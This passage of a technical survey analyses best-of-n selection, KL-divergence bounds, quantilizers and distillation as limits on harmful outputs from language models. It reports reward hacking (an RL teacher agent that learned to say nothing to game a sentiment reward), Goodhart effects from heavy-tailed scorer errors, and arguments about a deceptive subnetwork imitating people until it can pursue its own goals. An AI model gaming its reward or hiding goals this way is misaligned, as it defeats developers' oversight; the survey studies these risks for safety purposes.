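The search is simple if the curve of expected true quality has only one turning point. For best-of-n, it has at most one if true quality changes direction no more than once as the proxy score rises, which a developer can check in the labelled batch. Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that the curve has at most one turning point for any bounded measure of quality, under best-of-n and some similar rules, but this is too general. Suppose an output is good if its score falls between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1%, and bad otherwise. A single sample is good 40% of the time, best-of-3 61%, best-of-50 5% and best-of-5,000 99%. The curve turns twice,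 so a search could settle on the wrong point.

Khalaf and colleagues first tested the method on 60,000 responses to a single prompt, altering the scores so that higher ones meant lower quality at the top of the range. When this affected the top 5% of responses, soft best-of-n with a tuned β achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n with about 50 or more samples. They then trained small reward models to imitate a larger one, which stood in for human judges, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments. The small models were trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, with a quarter of the labels wrong in some runs. Where best-of-n overoptimized, the tuned soft version reached the same peak in true reward but did not decline afterwards. Some of the reward models were misleading from the start, and for these the best setting was β = 0, which means no selection.

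The need for trusted scores is the main limitation. If a developer can collect them only once, the tuned setting is an average over the calibration prompts, but the right amount of selection can differ greatly from one prompt to another.

Khalaf and colleagues also introduce best-of-Poisson, which sets the number of samples to one plus a Poisson random variable. If the scores are uniform between 0 and 1, its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of the smallest possible for the same average score. The improvement over best-of-n is small because best-of-n was already close to this optimum with a correct scorer. Best-of-Poisson also overoptimizes a bad scorer in the same way as best-of-n.

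### Making the scorer more accurate

All these rules take the scorer as given. In 2026, Kwok and colleagues tried to improve the scorer, using a general language model as the verifier without further training. People usually prompt such a model for a whole-number grade and take the most probable grade as the score. On Terminal-Bench, the set of command-line tasks, this led to ties in 27% of comparisons.

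Their verifier grades on a 20-step scale and averages the grades, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. If the model gives an answer a 60% probability of grade 15 and 40% of grade 16, the score is 15.4. Another answer with 90% on grade 15 and 10% on grade 14 scores 14.9. The usual method, which takes the most likely grade, would give both answers a 15.

Kwok and colleagues measured how often the verifier, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored a successful run above a failed run on the same task. They changed three things separately:

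| Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Average over 20 possible grades instead of using only the most probable one | 73.1% | 77.5% |
| Average 16 repeated evaluations instead of using one | 74.7% | 77.4% |
| Combine three criteria instead of using any one of them | 75.2–76.4% | 78.3% |

Each change helped by a few percentage points, but the verifier still got more than a fifth of the pairs wrong. Repeating an evaluation averages out random variation, but it can't remove a mistake that the model makes every time. Different criteria can catch different mistakes, which may be why three evaluations on separate criteria did slightly better than sixteen repetitions. This fits Iyengar's finding that extra judges help only when their mistakes differ.

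These accuracy figures come from typical pairs of runs, so they predict results at very large n poorly. They are more relevant to the 20 runs per task that Kwok and colleagues used to test their ranking method.

That ranking method compares samples with each other, which lets the verifier see two runs side by side. Comparing every pair among 20 runs takes 190 comparisons, so they use a cheaper tournament:

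1. Arrange the runs in a random ring and compare each with its two neighbours. Every run appears once in first position and once in second, which cancels out any preference the verifier has for one position.
2. Take the k runs with the best results so far as "pivots".
3. Compare every other run with each pivot, and the pivots with one another.
4. Return the run with the highest average result over all its comparisons.

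With three pivots, the tournament takes 74 comparisons instead of 190. The verifier's estimated probability that one run is better counts as a partial win, so a narrow preference contributes less than a clear one. Accuracy improved steadily with more pivots, and the tournament beat earlier ranking methods with fewer comparisons.

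## Whether a logarithmic divergence bound limits harm

Average quality and win rates say little about rare but very bad outputs. The slow growth of the KL divergence suggests an argument that best-of-n keeps such outputs rare:

1. The base policy rarely produces harmful outputs.
2. Best-of-n moves the policy by less than ln n nats, which stays small even when n is large.
3. Therefore, best-of-n rarely returns a harmful output.

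To test the argument, we can choose a set of outputs to count as harmful for a given prompt, such as code that would delete the user's files, and let p be their total probability under the base policy. The conclusion is correct when n × p is small, but it follows from the cap on likelihood ratios, which grows in proportion to n. The KL divergence alone doesn't support it.

### How much harm a KL budget allows

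Suppose p is one in a million, and a policy may diverge from the base policy by up to 5.91 nats, the formula's value for 1,000 samples. The cheapest way to make harm more frequent is to raise the probability of every harmful output by one factor and lower the probability of every other output by another. If the new policy does harm with probability P, its divergence is then

P × ln(P/p) + (1 − P) × ln((1 − P)/(1 − p))

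At P = 47.8%, the first term is 6.25 nats and the second is −0.34, which add up to the 5.91 nats the bound allows. A policy can therefore stay within this divergence from the base policy and still do harm almost half the time.

The bound allows so much harm because KL divergence counts only the logarithm of each likelihood ratio. Making a one-in-a-million event certain takes 13.8 nats, and making it happen half the time takes a little under half of that. Making harm rarer under the base policy barely lowers the amount of harm the bound allows. If p, the base policy's probability of harm, were one in a trillion, the same bound would still allow harm 23% of the time. For the bound to keep harm below 1%, p would have to be below about 10⁻²⁵⁹.

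Best-of-1,000 is much more restricted, because it can return a harmful output only if at least one of its samples is harmful. The chance of that is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, the formula for coverage, which gives 0.1% when p is one in a million. The table compares the two limits for this value of p.

| n | KL divergence (nats) | Most harm any policy with this divergence can do | Most harm best-of-n can do |
|---|---|---|---|
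| 10 | 1.40 | 13% | 0.001% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 27% | 0.006% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 48% | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 10.51 | 80% | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 12.82 | 94% | 63% |

A KL budget would have to be about 0.006 nats, a thousandth of the actual divergence, to guarantee the 0.1% limit in the third row on its own. So if a retrained model and best-of-1,000 have the same divergence, only best-of-1,000 is guaranteed to stay within that limit.

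The limit in the last column holds for any selector that returns one of the samples, even one tampered with to find harm. A selector that picks a harmful sample whenever there is one reaches the limit exactly. If the scorer's ranking is unrelated to harm, the rate stays at p, and if it ranks every harmful output below every harmless one, the rate falls to pⁿ. The limit also holds for the average p across prompts, because the curve 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ flattens as p rises. If p averages one in a million, best-of-1,000 returns a harmful output on at most 0.1% of prompts overall, although the risk on a particular prompt can be far higher.

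Like coverage, the limit at first grows almost in proportion to n. Going from a thousand samples to a million adds only 6.9 nats to the divergence but raises the limit from 0.1% to 63%.

### Counting selection in bits

A related argument measures selection in bits. Choosing the best of 1,000 outputs supplies about 10 bits of selection, because 2¹⁰ is roughly 1,000. The choices in an essay amount to thousands of bits, so 10 bits may seem too few to steer a model towards anything dangerous.

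The bound should be compared with the rarity of the harm, however long the output is. An output with a probability of one in a million has a rarity of about 20 bits. Ten bits of selection, or about 1,000 samples, give only a 2⁻¹⁰ chance of reaching it, or about 0.1%, because each missing bit halves the chance. Twenty bits, or about a million samples, make reaching it likely. Twenty bits is tiny compared with the information in an essay, and some harms may require far fewer. If a coding assistant includes a command that deletes the wrong folder in one answer out of 1,000, ten bits are enough to make reaching that answer likely.

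The argument fails if the bits measure average divergence. The 5.91 nats in the example equal 8.5 bits, and at that average divergence a policy other than best-of-n could do harm 48% of the time.

### What it takes to establish that harm is rare

Developers rarely know p, the probability that a single sample is harmful. If none of N independent samples is harmful, p is below about 3/N with 95% confidence. Best-of-n is guaranteed to return a harmful output at most once in 1,000 uses, whatever the scorer rewards, only if p is at most about 1/(1,000 × n). Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 × n samples, all harmless, or three million for n = 1,000.

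Testing the selected outputs directly takes the same amount of sampling, since 3,000 selected outputs require 3,000 × n draws, but someone has to check only 3,000 outputs for harm instead of three million. The result applies only to the scorer used in the test, so a developer who replaces the reward model has to repeat the test, whereas the limit based on p still holds.

Both kinds of test are reliable only if the test prompts resemble those in use. Even a correct limit can allow many harmful outputs when there are many prompts. If p is one in a million, the base policy produces about one harmful output over a million prompts, and best-of-1,000 could produce about a thousand.

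### Quantilizers

A cap on likelihood ratios can also be the starting point for a selection rule. Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, which Sriraman and Block's variant of best-of-n approximates. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces it as an alternative to agents that maximise a goal, which can find dangerous unintended solutions if the goal leaves something out. For example, a system might try to win money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. The base policy might weight actions by how likely a person is to take them, so that crashing the market would be very rare.

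A quantilizer that draws from the top fraction q has a KL divergence of ln(1/q) from the base policy and makes no output more than 1/q times as likely. If the base policy does harm with probability p, the quantilizer therefore does harm with probability at most p/q. The same reasoning covers harms of different sizes. Suppose every output does some amount of harm, zero or more, that the score ignores. The base policy's average harm is q times the average in the top fraction, plus 1 − q times the average in the rest. The second part can't be negative, so the quantilizer's average harm is at most 1/q times the base policy's. MIRI reports that choosing from the top 10% does at most 10 times as much harm on average as following the base policy, and choosing from the top 1% at most 100 times as much.

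Taylor also proves that quantilizers are optimal among rules with this guarantee. A rule that makes some output more than 1/q times as likely breaks the guarantee if that output carries all the hidden cost, so any rule with the guarantee must stay within this cap. A quantilizer gets the highest average score under the cap because it raises the probability of the best outputs by the full factor of 1/q until no probability is left to assign.

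Best-of-n has the same cap as a quantilizer with q = 1/n, so its average hidden cost is at most n times the base policy's. Each extra sample loosens this cap but doesn't affect a quantilizer's, which depends only on q.

The guarantee needs conditions on the hidden costs:

- **They must not be negative.** *When to use quantilization*, a 2019 post by Ryan Carey, recovers Taylor's original setting by allowing hidden effects to be losses but never gains. If half of the base policy's outputs had a hidden benefit of 1 and half a hidden cost of 1, the average would be zero, and ten times zero would say nothing about a rule that chose only the costly half.
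- **Their average must be finite and tolerable.** If one output in a billion caused a trillion dollars of damage, it would add $1,000 to the base policy's average cost per output, and a quantilizer with q = 10% could raise that to $10,000. An upper limit on the cost of any single output prevents very rare outputs from dominating the average in this way.

MIRI adds that quantilizers depend strongly on the base policy and behave poorly in repeated games, where a system makes many choices in succession.

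Quantilizers may have an advantage over systems that accept any "good enough" action. Such a system might satisfy its goal by building a maximiser and handing the task over to it. MIRI argues that a quantilizer would avoid this if the base policy is very unlikely to delegate in this way. If the base policy delegates once in a million times, the cap ensures that a quantilizer with q = 10% does so at most once in 100,000.

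### Whether extra power always costs safety

The blog post *Quantilizers and Generative Models* objects that quantilizing offers little advantage over sampling once from a model trained on human text. A single sample is about as safe as a person, but no more capable. Selection can find a better answer only by choosing outputs that are rarer under the base policy, which weakens the guarantee by the same factor. A user looking for brilliant biology research might get the work of an exceptional biologist, or of a deceptive AI posing as one. The post also notes that selecting from the top fraction q of outputs takes computation proportional to 1/q but provides only log₂(1/q) bits of selection.

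If a user draws 30,000 samples to find a proof that appears once in 10,000 samples, the guarantee allows a one-in-a-million harm to appear up to 3% of the time. That limit is for the worst possible scorer, and the actual risk depends on how the scorer ranks harmful outputs. If its ranking is unrelated to harm, selection improves quality and leaves the rate of harm unchanged. A proof checker that accepts only valid proofs of the stated theorem leaves little room for a harmful output of any other kind.

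A reply in the post's comments says that quantilizers were meant to be safer than systems that don't start from a generative model, not to make a generative model safer. Suppose the highest-scoring output is harmful and has a base probability of one in a trillion. A full optimiser that searches every possible output always returns it, while best-of-1,000 returns it about once in a billion runs. The reply applies only if the base distribution is safe and modest filtering is enough for the task.

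The commenter also expects the trade-off between selection and safety to matter less than a base distribution that was unsafe to begin with.

### Behaviour that no demonstrator would produce

People usually trust an imitation policy because they trust its demonstrators. But p is a property of the model, and it can be above zero for something no demonstrator would do.

Even if the demonstrators are trustworthy, a policy with a small KL divergence from their imitator may not be, as Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show with a simple example in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. Suppose the demonstrators never take a certain action, and the imitator takes it 0.5% of the time. The divergence from the demonstrators' policy to the imitator's is only 0.005 nats, so the imitator is an excellent copy by the standard of imitation training. A third policy that behaves exactly like the imitator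 has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the demonstrators, because it sometimes takes the action they never take.

Cohen and colleagues argue that such gaps are unavoidable in new situations, and that optimisation will find them. They study an idealised imitator that treats every computer program as a possible description of its demonstrators. It gives a program of L bits an initial weight of 2⁻ᴸ, so simpler explanations count for more, and then reweights the programs by how well they predict the recorded behaviour. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

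1. Take any program that describes the demonstrators well. Another program behaves identically until some simple event that has never happened before, and from then on does whatever earns the most reward.
2. Describing the event, the reward and the search for a strategy takes some number of extra bits, Δ. The second program therefore starts with at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the first.
3. Until the event happens, both programs make the same predictions, so no amount of data can change their relative weights.
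4. When the event happens, the imitator still gives the reward-seeking strategy a probability of roughly 2^−Δ. A policy that follows that strategy every time diverges from the imitator by only about Δ × ln 2 nats.

Reward-seeking behaviour matters because it has a short description, and an open-minded imitator should be especially slow to rule out simple behaviour when it has no relevant experience.

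More training data barely helps. Δ grows as the simplest new events appear in the data and stop being new, but the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Cohen and colleagues compare this to self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

The result weakens the guarantee from a KL budget much more than the one from best-of-n. If Δ is 30 bits, the imitator gives the strategy a probability of about one in a billion. A policy with a budget of 5.91 nats could still follow it 31% of the time, while best-of-1,000 could return it at most about one time in a million. Best-of-n would need about a billion samples to make it likely. But real models are not ideal Bayesian reasoners, so nobody can work out Δ for a particular behaviour this way, and it might be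 much smaller than 30 bits.

### A teacher who learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument by training an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral, an open language model, served as the base policy and also wrote the student's replies. After each reply, a separate model scored how positive the student sounded, and that score was the agent's reward. The agent had a fixed KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole 256-token conversation.

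With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then stayed silent too, and an empty reply counted as neutral, with a reward of 0.5 out of 1. Starting the silence used a large share of the divergence budget, but continuing it used very little, because silence is a likely continuation once both sides have been silent for a while. The agent with 10 nats did the same with moderate success.

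The researchers doubt that even one in e¹⁰ (about 22,000) real conversations in the training data contains a teacher who repeatedly answers a student with silence. The agent therefore probably diverged from the people behind the data by more than 10 nats while staying within 10 nats of the model that imitates them. When GPT-3.5 judged pairs of transcripts, it preferred the untrained base model to the 10-nat agent 85% of the time and to the 20-nat agent 89% of the time.

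Silence was about as frequent in longer conversations as in shorter ones with a budget of 10 nats, and more frequent with 20, although the same total budget allowed less divergence per token. Behaviour can therefore change completely even when the divergence per token is small.

The experiment supports the claims that an imitator gives simple, non-human behaviour too much probability and that an optimiser can exploit this. It doesn't test whether strategies that earn nearly the maximum reward are generally simple, and the harm was mild. Best-of-n is unlikely to reach the larger budget of 20 nats in practice, because that would take about 1.3 billion samples.

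### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the ordinary imitator with a pessimistic one. It keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. Suppose one model gives actions A, B and C probabilities of 70%, 30% and 0%, and another gives them 60%, 20% and 20%. The pessimistic imitator uses 60%, 20% and 0%. These add up to 80%, so in the remaining 20% of cases it asks a person what to do.

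If the set contains a correct model of the demonstrator, no action is more likely under the pessimistic imitator than under the demonstrator. The same would hold for each draw in best-of-n, so p in the limit 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ could be the demonstrator's rate of harm. An action that the demonstrator never takes could not appear among the samples.

This design comes from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022), which proves that requests for help quickly become rare. However, the imitator takes too much computation to implement exactly, and the later paper contains no experiments with it. Several separately trained networks could stand in for the set of plausible models, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that the networks cover all the relevant possibilities.

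### The case that faithful imitation is safe

Two of the same researchers, Cohen and Hutter (2025), argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that plain imitation of people, even by an advanced system, would very likely not cause human extinction. No person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept extinction if they had it. Training pushes an imitator to be indistinguishable from a human, and a system that gained such control and accepted extinction would be easy to tell apart from one.

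Cohen and Hutter then answer six arguments to the contrary. In one of them, David Krueger argues that "achieve this goal optimally" can be a simpler description of someone's behaviour than "achieve it as a person would", so an imitator might learn to pursue goals without human restraint. They reply that a predictor has to fit all of its data, and that even very thorough human effort looks nothing like seizing the world's resources to ensure success.

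This is compatible with the result about KL budgets. An imitator can assign the reward-seeking explanation a weight of one in a billion, which is too small to matter in a single sample but large enough for a strong optimiser to exploit.

Evan Hubinger and colleagues make another argument, that a network might contain a goal-directed part that imitates people during training so that it can act on its own goals later. Cohen and Hutter answer that nothing in imitation training would lead such a part to model a world beyond its current computation. They add that training would gradually remove it, since its only useful job would be to approve the imitation. They admit that this second reply depends on the network's design and is not conclusive.

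The case for imitation has two weaknesses when used to support best-of-n. First, one reason nobody has ever gained total control is that nobody has had the means, so the record is weak evidence of what a person, or a good imitation of one, would do with much greater power. Second, a model can imitate people almost perfectly and still do something unhuman once in a million outputs. The divergence from the demonstrators to such a model is about a millionth of a nat, so an observer would need on the order of a million outputs to notice the difference, yet selection can make these unhuman outputs common.

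The argument also covers only extinction. Demonstrators write insults, scams and insecure code, and a faithful imitator reproduces them at the same rate. For ordinary harms like these, the chance p per sample may be closer to one in a hundred than one in a million, and best-of-100 could then return a harmful output 63% of the time if the scorer ranked such outputs highest.

### When the base policy was itself trained by reinforcement

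The case for imitation doesn't cover base policies trained with reinforcement learning. Cohen and Hutter contrast imitators with reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term, which they consider a serious danger. Developers train these agents to be as competent as possible rather than as human-like as possible.

Best-of-n can still make an output at most n times as likely as it is under the model being sampled, but that model is now the trained one. If training made an output R times as likely as under the imitation policy, best-of-n can raise that factor to as much as n × R. In the earlier example with scores from 0 to 1, a KL penalty with β = 0.1 allowed ratios of up to about 22,000. An output with a probability of one in a billion under the imitation policy could then reach 22 in a million after training, and best-of-1,000 could return it about 2% of the time. Best-of-1,000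 applied directly to the imitation policy would return it at most once in a million times.

The risk is greater when the same reward model guides both training and selection. Training makes the outputs that the reward model overrates more common, and selection then favors them again.

Reinforcement learning can also lower p, for example when developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests. To find out whether it has raised or lowered p for a particular harm, developers have to measure p on the trained model, at the temperature they will use. They can no longer infer it from the trustworthiness of the original demonstrators.

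### Heavy-tailed errors in the score

A KL budget is also weak protection when the scorer occasionally makes enormous errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the proxy score as true quality plus an error with a heavy tail, meaning that the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential. It proves that some policies then reach an arbitrarily high average proxy score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence, while their true quality is no better than the base policy's.

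Such a policy behaves like the base policy almost all the time but rarely returns an output with an enormous error. In the example from the section on graded rewards, 1% of a policy's outputs were ones that the base policy produces once in 10¹⁸ samples. The high values in that example were real, but a scorer's errors can have the same distribution.

Best-of-n can make an output at most n times as likely as it is in a single sample. The policy in the example makes some outputs 10¹⁶ times as likely, so best-of-n would need at least 10¹⁶ samples to match it. With 1,000 samples, it would return one of those outputs at most once in 10¹⁵ runs.

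But the cap doesn't make the high-scoring outputs better. In a second theorem, Kwa and colleagues consider a rule that accepts only outputs scoring above a threshold, as a quantilizer does. If the error is independent of true quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true quality of the accepted outputs returns to the base policy's average as the threshold rises, because the highest scores come almost entirely from large errors.

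For example, suppose true quality is normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1, and the error is always at least 1 and exceeds x with probability 1/x³. A numerical calculation gives the following gains in true quality for a quantilizer:

| Fraction of outputs it chooses from | Gain in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Top 10% | 1.3 |
| Top 1% | 0.75 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.3 |
| Top one in a million | 0.03 |

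Best-of-n loses its benefit in the same way as n grows, because the outputs it selects come from higher and higher in the ranking. If the errors are independent, this wastes computation but does no harm, since the selected outputs are no worse on average than ordinary ones. Selection becomes harmful when the outputs with the largest errors also tend to be bad.

Kwa and colleagues found no clear sign of heavy tails in the two reward models they examined. Scores from Starling 7B, the larger one, looked roughly normal on 16,000 texts written by a chat model. They also searched for token sequences with very high scores. The highest-scoring one they found was so improbable under the chat model that returning it 1% of the time would require more than 13 nats of divergence from that model and raise the average score by less than 0.03 points. Their search covered only a tiny part of all possible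 sequences, and light-tailed scores are good but indirect evidence of light-tailed errors.

Light tails do not guarantee a good result either. Gao and colleagues saw true quality fall under heavy selection. Kwa and colleagues think this probably happened because scoring errors and true quality are related, so that whatever earns an answer an undeserved high score also makes it worse.

In reinforcement learning, developers can sometimes prevent the heavy-tailed failure by rescaling the reward so that extreme values count for less. Rescaling doesn't help best-of-n, which uses only the order of the scores.

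## Selection repeated over steps and training rounds

The cap of n on likelihood ratios applies to a single selection. A system can also select at every step of an answer or plan, and developers can train a new model on selected outputs and then select among that model's outputs. In both cases the caps multiply, so repeated small selections can take a system very far from the imitation policy it started with.

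### A choice at every step

Suppose a system works in T steps. At each step it draws n candidates from the base policy, given the steps already chosen, and keeps the highest-scoring one. The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so its likelihood ratio is a product too. Each step contributes a factor of at most n, and the whole output can become up to n^T times as likely. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the KL divergence can reach

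T × (ln n − (n − 1)/n)

With 16 candidates at each of 100 steps, the KL bound is about 184 nats, and likelihood ratios are capped at 16^100, or about 10^120. A single selection among whole outputs would need about 10^80 samples to have the same KL bound.

Beirami and colleagues prove the bound for text, using the average number of selections per output as T because outputs vary in length. When steps are short, the true divergence can be much lower than the bound. If a step is a single token and the model is almost certain which token comes next, the 16 candidates are usually identical, in which case selection has no effect.

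Suppose a plan has ten steps, and the base policy takes each one with probability 0.1 given the steps before it. The base policy then produces the whole plan once in ten billion attempts on average. Selecting among 16 whole plans raises that at most sixteenfold, to 1.6 in a billion. If the system instead selects among 16 candidates at every step, and the scorer always ranks the plan's next step first, it takes each step with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or 81.5%. It completes the plan with probability 0.815¹⁰, or about 13%.

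Both methods generate 160 candidate steps. Selecting among whole plans would take about 1.4 billion plans to reach a 13% success rate. Stepwise selection reaches 99% with 64 candidates per step.

The 13% depends on a scorer that favours the plan from its first step. A scorer that gives the finished plan a high score but not its early steps would raise the plan's probability much less. But a person reviewing the steps one at a time could easily miss the plan, because the base policy takes each step a tenth of the time and only the combination is rare.

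The example also illustrates MIRI's warning that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. A quantilizer that draws from the top 10% of whole plans would produce this plan at most once in a billion draws, while one that draws from the top 10% at every step would produce it every time. This is because the plan's next step makes up exactly the top 10% at each point.

Adding up KL divergences understates how much stepwise selection can do. Choosing between two candidates at each of 20 steps has a total bound of 3.86 nats, the same as a single best-of-128. If each step of a 20-step plan has a base probability of one half, the whole plan has a probability of about one in a million. Best-of-128 can return that plan at most 0.012% of the time, while choosing between two candidates at each step can produce it 0.32% of the time.

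### Selecting text in blocks

Blockwise best-of-n applies stepwise selection to text. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, describe the procedure:

1. Sample n continuations of a fixed number of tokens from the base model.
2. Score each one and keep the best.
3. Repeat from the extended text until the chosen block ends the response.

This requires a scorer that can judge unfinished text. Mudgal and colleagues train one to predict the final reward, averaged over the ways the base model might complete the response. In the first version, the base model completes many responses, and the scorer learns to predict each final reward from the partial text. In the second, the scorer learns to match its current prediction to the average of its predictions after each possible next token, weighted by the base model's probabilities. The second version can learn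 from responses that the base model didn't write.

The user can start reading after the first block instead of waiting for n complete responses. Mudgal and colleagues also report that the method reached the same reward as ordinary best-of-n with as few as a tenth of the samples.

*Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar comparison on 1,024 prompts from a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. Choosing among four continuations every 16 tokens gave a higher worst-case reward than choosing among 16 whole responses of 256 tokens, while generating a quarter as much text. However, blockwise selection can move the policy much further. A 256-token response involves 16 selections, so the blockwise bound is 10.2 nats, compared with 1.84 for best-of-16. Ordinary best-of-n would need about 70,000 samples to reach a bound of 10.2 nats. Mudgal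 and colleagues limited their comparisons to less than 10 nats because policies show significant signs of overfitting to the reward beyond that point.

### Why blocks gain more per sample

Selecting among whole long responses means taking their bad parts along with the good. Suppose a response has 100 sentences, each independently good half the time, and we measure quality by the number of good sentences. Nearly all responses have between 40 and 60 good sentences, so the best of 16 averages only about 59. Choosing the better of two candidates for each sentence gives 75 on average. A single sampled response has at least 75 good sentences about once in 3.5 million attempts.

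*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves the general pattern for quality that is an average over independent parts. To raise average quality per part by a fixed amount, selection among whole sequences needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with their length, while selection at each part needs a number that doesn't depend on length. The paper notes that real text doesn't have independent parts and that scoring every part can take a lot of computation. The scorer can be much smaller than the model that writes the text, which reduces that computation.

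Stepwise selection needs far fewer samples than best-of-n over whole responses, but its divergence from the base policy is similar. In the example with 100 sentences, the stepwise policy is 13.1 nats from the base policy. Best-of-n needs 3.5 million whole responses to reach about the same quality, with a bound of 14.1 nats. In practice, selection among whole outputs keeps divergence low because a large divergence would take too many samples, and stepwise selection removes that limit.

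### Best-of-n applied to a best-of-m policy

Selection can also build up across training rounds. Suppose developers train a new model so that one sample from it has the same distribution as the best of m samples from the original. If they then apply best-of-n to the new model with the same scorer, the result is equivalent to applying best-of-mn to the original.

To prove this, let F be the probability that one output of the original policy scores no higher than s. The best of m outputs scores no higher than s only if all m do, which has probability F^m. A single output of the copy has the same probability of scoring no higher than s. The best of n outputs from the copy therefore scores no higher than s with probability (F^m)^n = F^(mn), which is also the probability for the best of mn original outputs. This holds for every s, so the two policies are the same if they break ties the same way.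 A knockout tournament works similarly, since the best of the group winners is the best of all the entrants.

Five rounds of best-of-16 are therefore equivalent to one round with 16⁵, or 1,048,576, samples. The table tracks a harmful output that the base policy produces once in a million samples and that the scorer ranks highest.

| Round | Equivalent n | KL from the previous round (nats) | Sum of the rounds so far | KL from the original policy | Rate of harm |
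|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 1.84 | 1.84 | 1.84 | 0.0016% |
| 2 | 256 | 1.84 | 3.67 | 4.55 | 0.026% |
| 3 | 4,096 | 1.84 | 5.51 | 7.32 | 0.41% |
| 4 | 65,536 | 1.84 | 7.34 | 10.09 | 6.3% |
| 5 | 1,048,576 | 1.84 | 9.18 | 12.86 | 65% |

A developer who compares each round only with the previous one would measure the same modest 1.84 nats every time. Adding up the five rounds gives 9.18 nats, but the final model's divergence from the original is 12.86. The sum is too low because the final outputs come from the very top of the original ranking, where each of the first four rounds raised probabilities by almost the full factor of 16. Averaged over those outputs, each of these rounds contributes nearly ln 16, or 2.77 nats. Splitting the same selection into smaller rounds widens the gap. Twenty rounds of best-of-2 also amount to best-of-1,048,576, but their separate divergences add up to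 only 3.86 nats.

If the scorer changes between rounds, the rounds no longer combine into one large best-of-n. The caps still multiply, because each round makes any output at most n times as likely as it was in the round before.

Selection over training rounds can also be combined with selection at each step. In the ten-step example, an exact copy of the stepwise policy completes the plan 13% of the time without selection. Selecting among 16 candidates at each of the copy's steps makes it almost certain to complete the plan.

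### Training a model to copy the selection

Developers call this kind of copying distillation. They use it mainly to save computation, since the distilled model generates only one answer per query. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2025) relates repeated distillation to iterated amplification, an earlier proposal in which developers spend extra computation to get better work from a model, train the model to do that work directly, and repeat.

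The simplest way to train a model to imitate the best-of-n policy is to fine-tune the base model on the winning outputs. With unlimited data this would reproduce the policy exactly, but Gui and colleagues found that in practice it improved only marginally on the base model. This method trains on only one of every n outputs.

Their own method, BoNBoN, also uses the worst of the n outputs. It trains the model to widen the gap between the log-probabilities of the best and worst outputs by a known amount, which the best-of-n density determines:

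(n − 1) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1))

For n = 8, this averages about 18 nats. Gui and colleagues report that the resulting model came close to best-of-8 and had a much higher win rate than other trained models that changed answer length as little.

*Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (Amini, Vieira and colleagues, 2024) instead minimises the KL divergence from the trained model to the best-of-n policy. On summarization and on generating text with a required property, the resulting model came closer to best-of-n's performance than the other trained models did, though best-of-n was still the most effective.

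Sessa and colleagues train a model to copy the best-of-n policy by combining both directions of the KL divergence between the two. Minimizing the divergence with the best-of-n policy as the first argument is the same as fine-tuning on winners, which can leave the copy too spread out. The reverse direction can make the copy collapse onto a few outputs. On a summarization task, an equal mix brought the copy close to the best-of-n policy in both directions.

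They also use the composition result to reach large values of n with few samples. Their practical algorithm repeatedly trains the model to imitate best-of-2 sampling from an "anchor", whose parameters are a running average of the model's recent ones. Each training prompt needs only one sample from the model and two from the anchor. In an earlier version of the experiment, models trained to imitate best-of-4, best-of-8 and best-of-16 sampling stopped improving early, while repeated rounds of best-of-2 or best-of-4 kept raising the score.

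This makes large divergences practical to reach with best-of-n. Eight exact rounds of best-of-16 would exceed a divergence of 20 nats, which a single selection would need about 1.3 billion samples to reach.

### Whether the rounds stop by themselves

According to Sessa and colleagues, one advantage of the algorithm is that developers don't have to fix the strength of the KL penalty in advance. When they trained Gemma 7B, an open Google model, the score kept improving and the divergence from the original policy rose steadily. The algorithm allows an additional KL penalty, but measures it from the anchor. Because the anchor moves along with the model, the penalty slows the drift but doesn't limit how far it can go.

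*Faster WIND* (Yang, Mei and colleagues, 2024) studies repeated rounds in which each policy is the best-of-n version of the last. As the rounds continue, the policies approach one that no other policy can beat more than half the time, according to the scorer. For a single prompt, this limiting policy returns only the top-scoring outputs, including any that the scorer overrates.

The researchers also analyse rounds that mix the original policy back in, using a weighted geometric mean of the policies' probabilities. The limit then includes a KL penalty measured from the original policy. The weights determine how much this restrains the drift. To see this with the best-of-n density, suppose every output has a negligible probability and the current policy is equivalent to best-of-k. Its best-of-2 version has a density proportional to u^(2k−1), and mixing in the original with weight w changes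 this to u^((1−w)(2k−1)).

With 60% weight on the original, the policy settles at the equivalent of best-of-3. With 40%, the equivalent n grows by more than 20% a round and exceeds 27,000 after 50 rounds. A real model has a finite set of outputs, so growth eventually stops, but perhaps not until the highest-scoring outputs dominate.

### How real copies differ from exact ones

Some errors, such as those from fine-tuning on winners, make a copy weaker than the policy it imitates. Others come from estimating an output's rank. Sessa and colleagues estimate an output's quantile as the fraction of reference samples that score no higher, and the best-of-n formula raises that quantile to the power n − 1. For n = 16, an output at the 95th percentile should have a factor of 0.95¹⁵, or 0.46. With 16 reference samples, the estimated quantile might be 15/16 or 16/16, which makes the factor 0.38 or 1.

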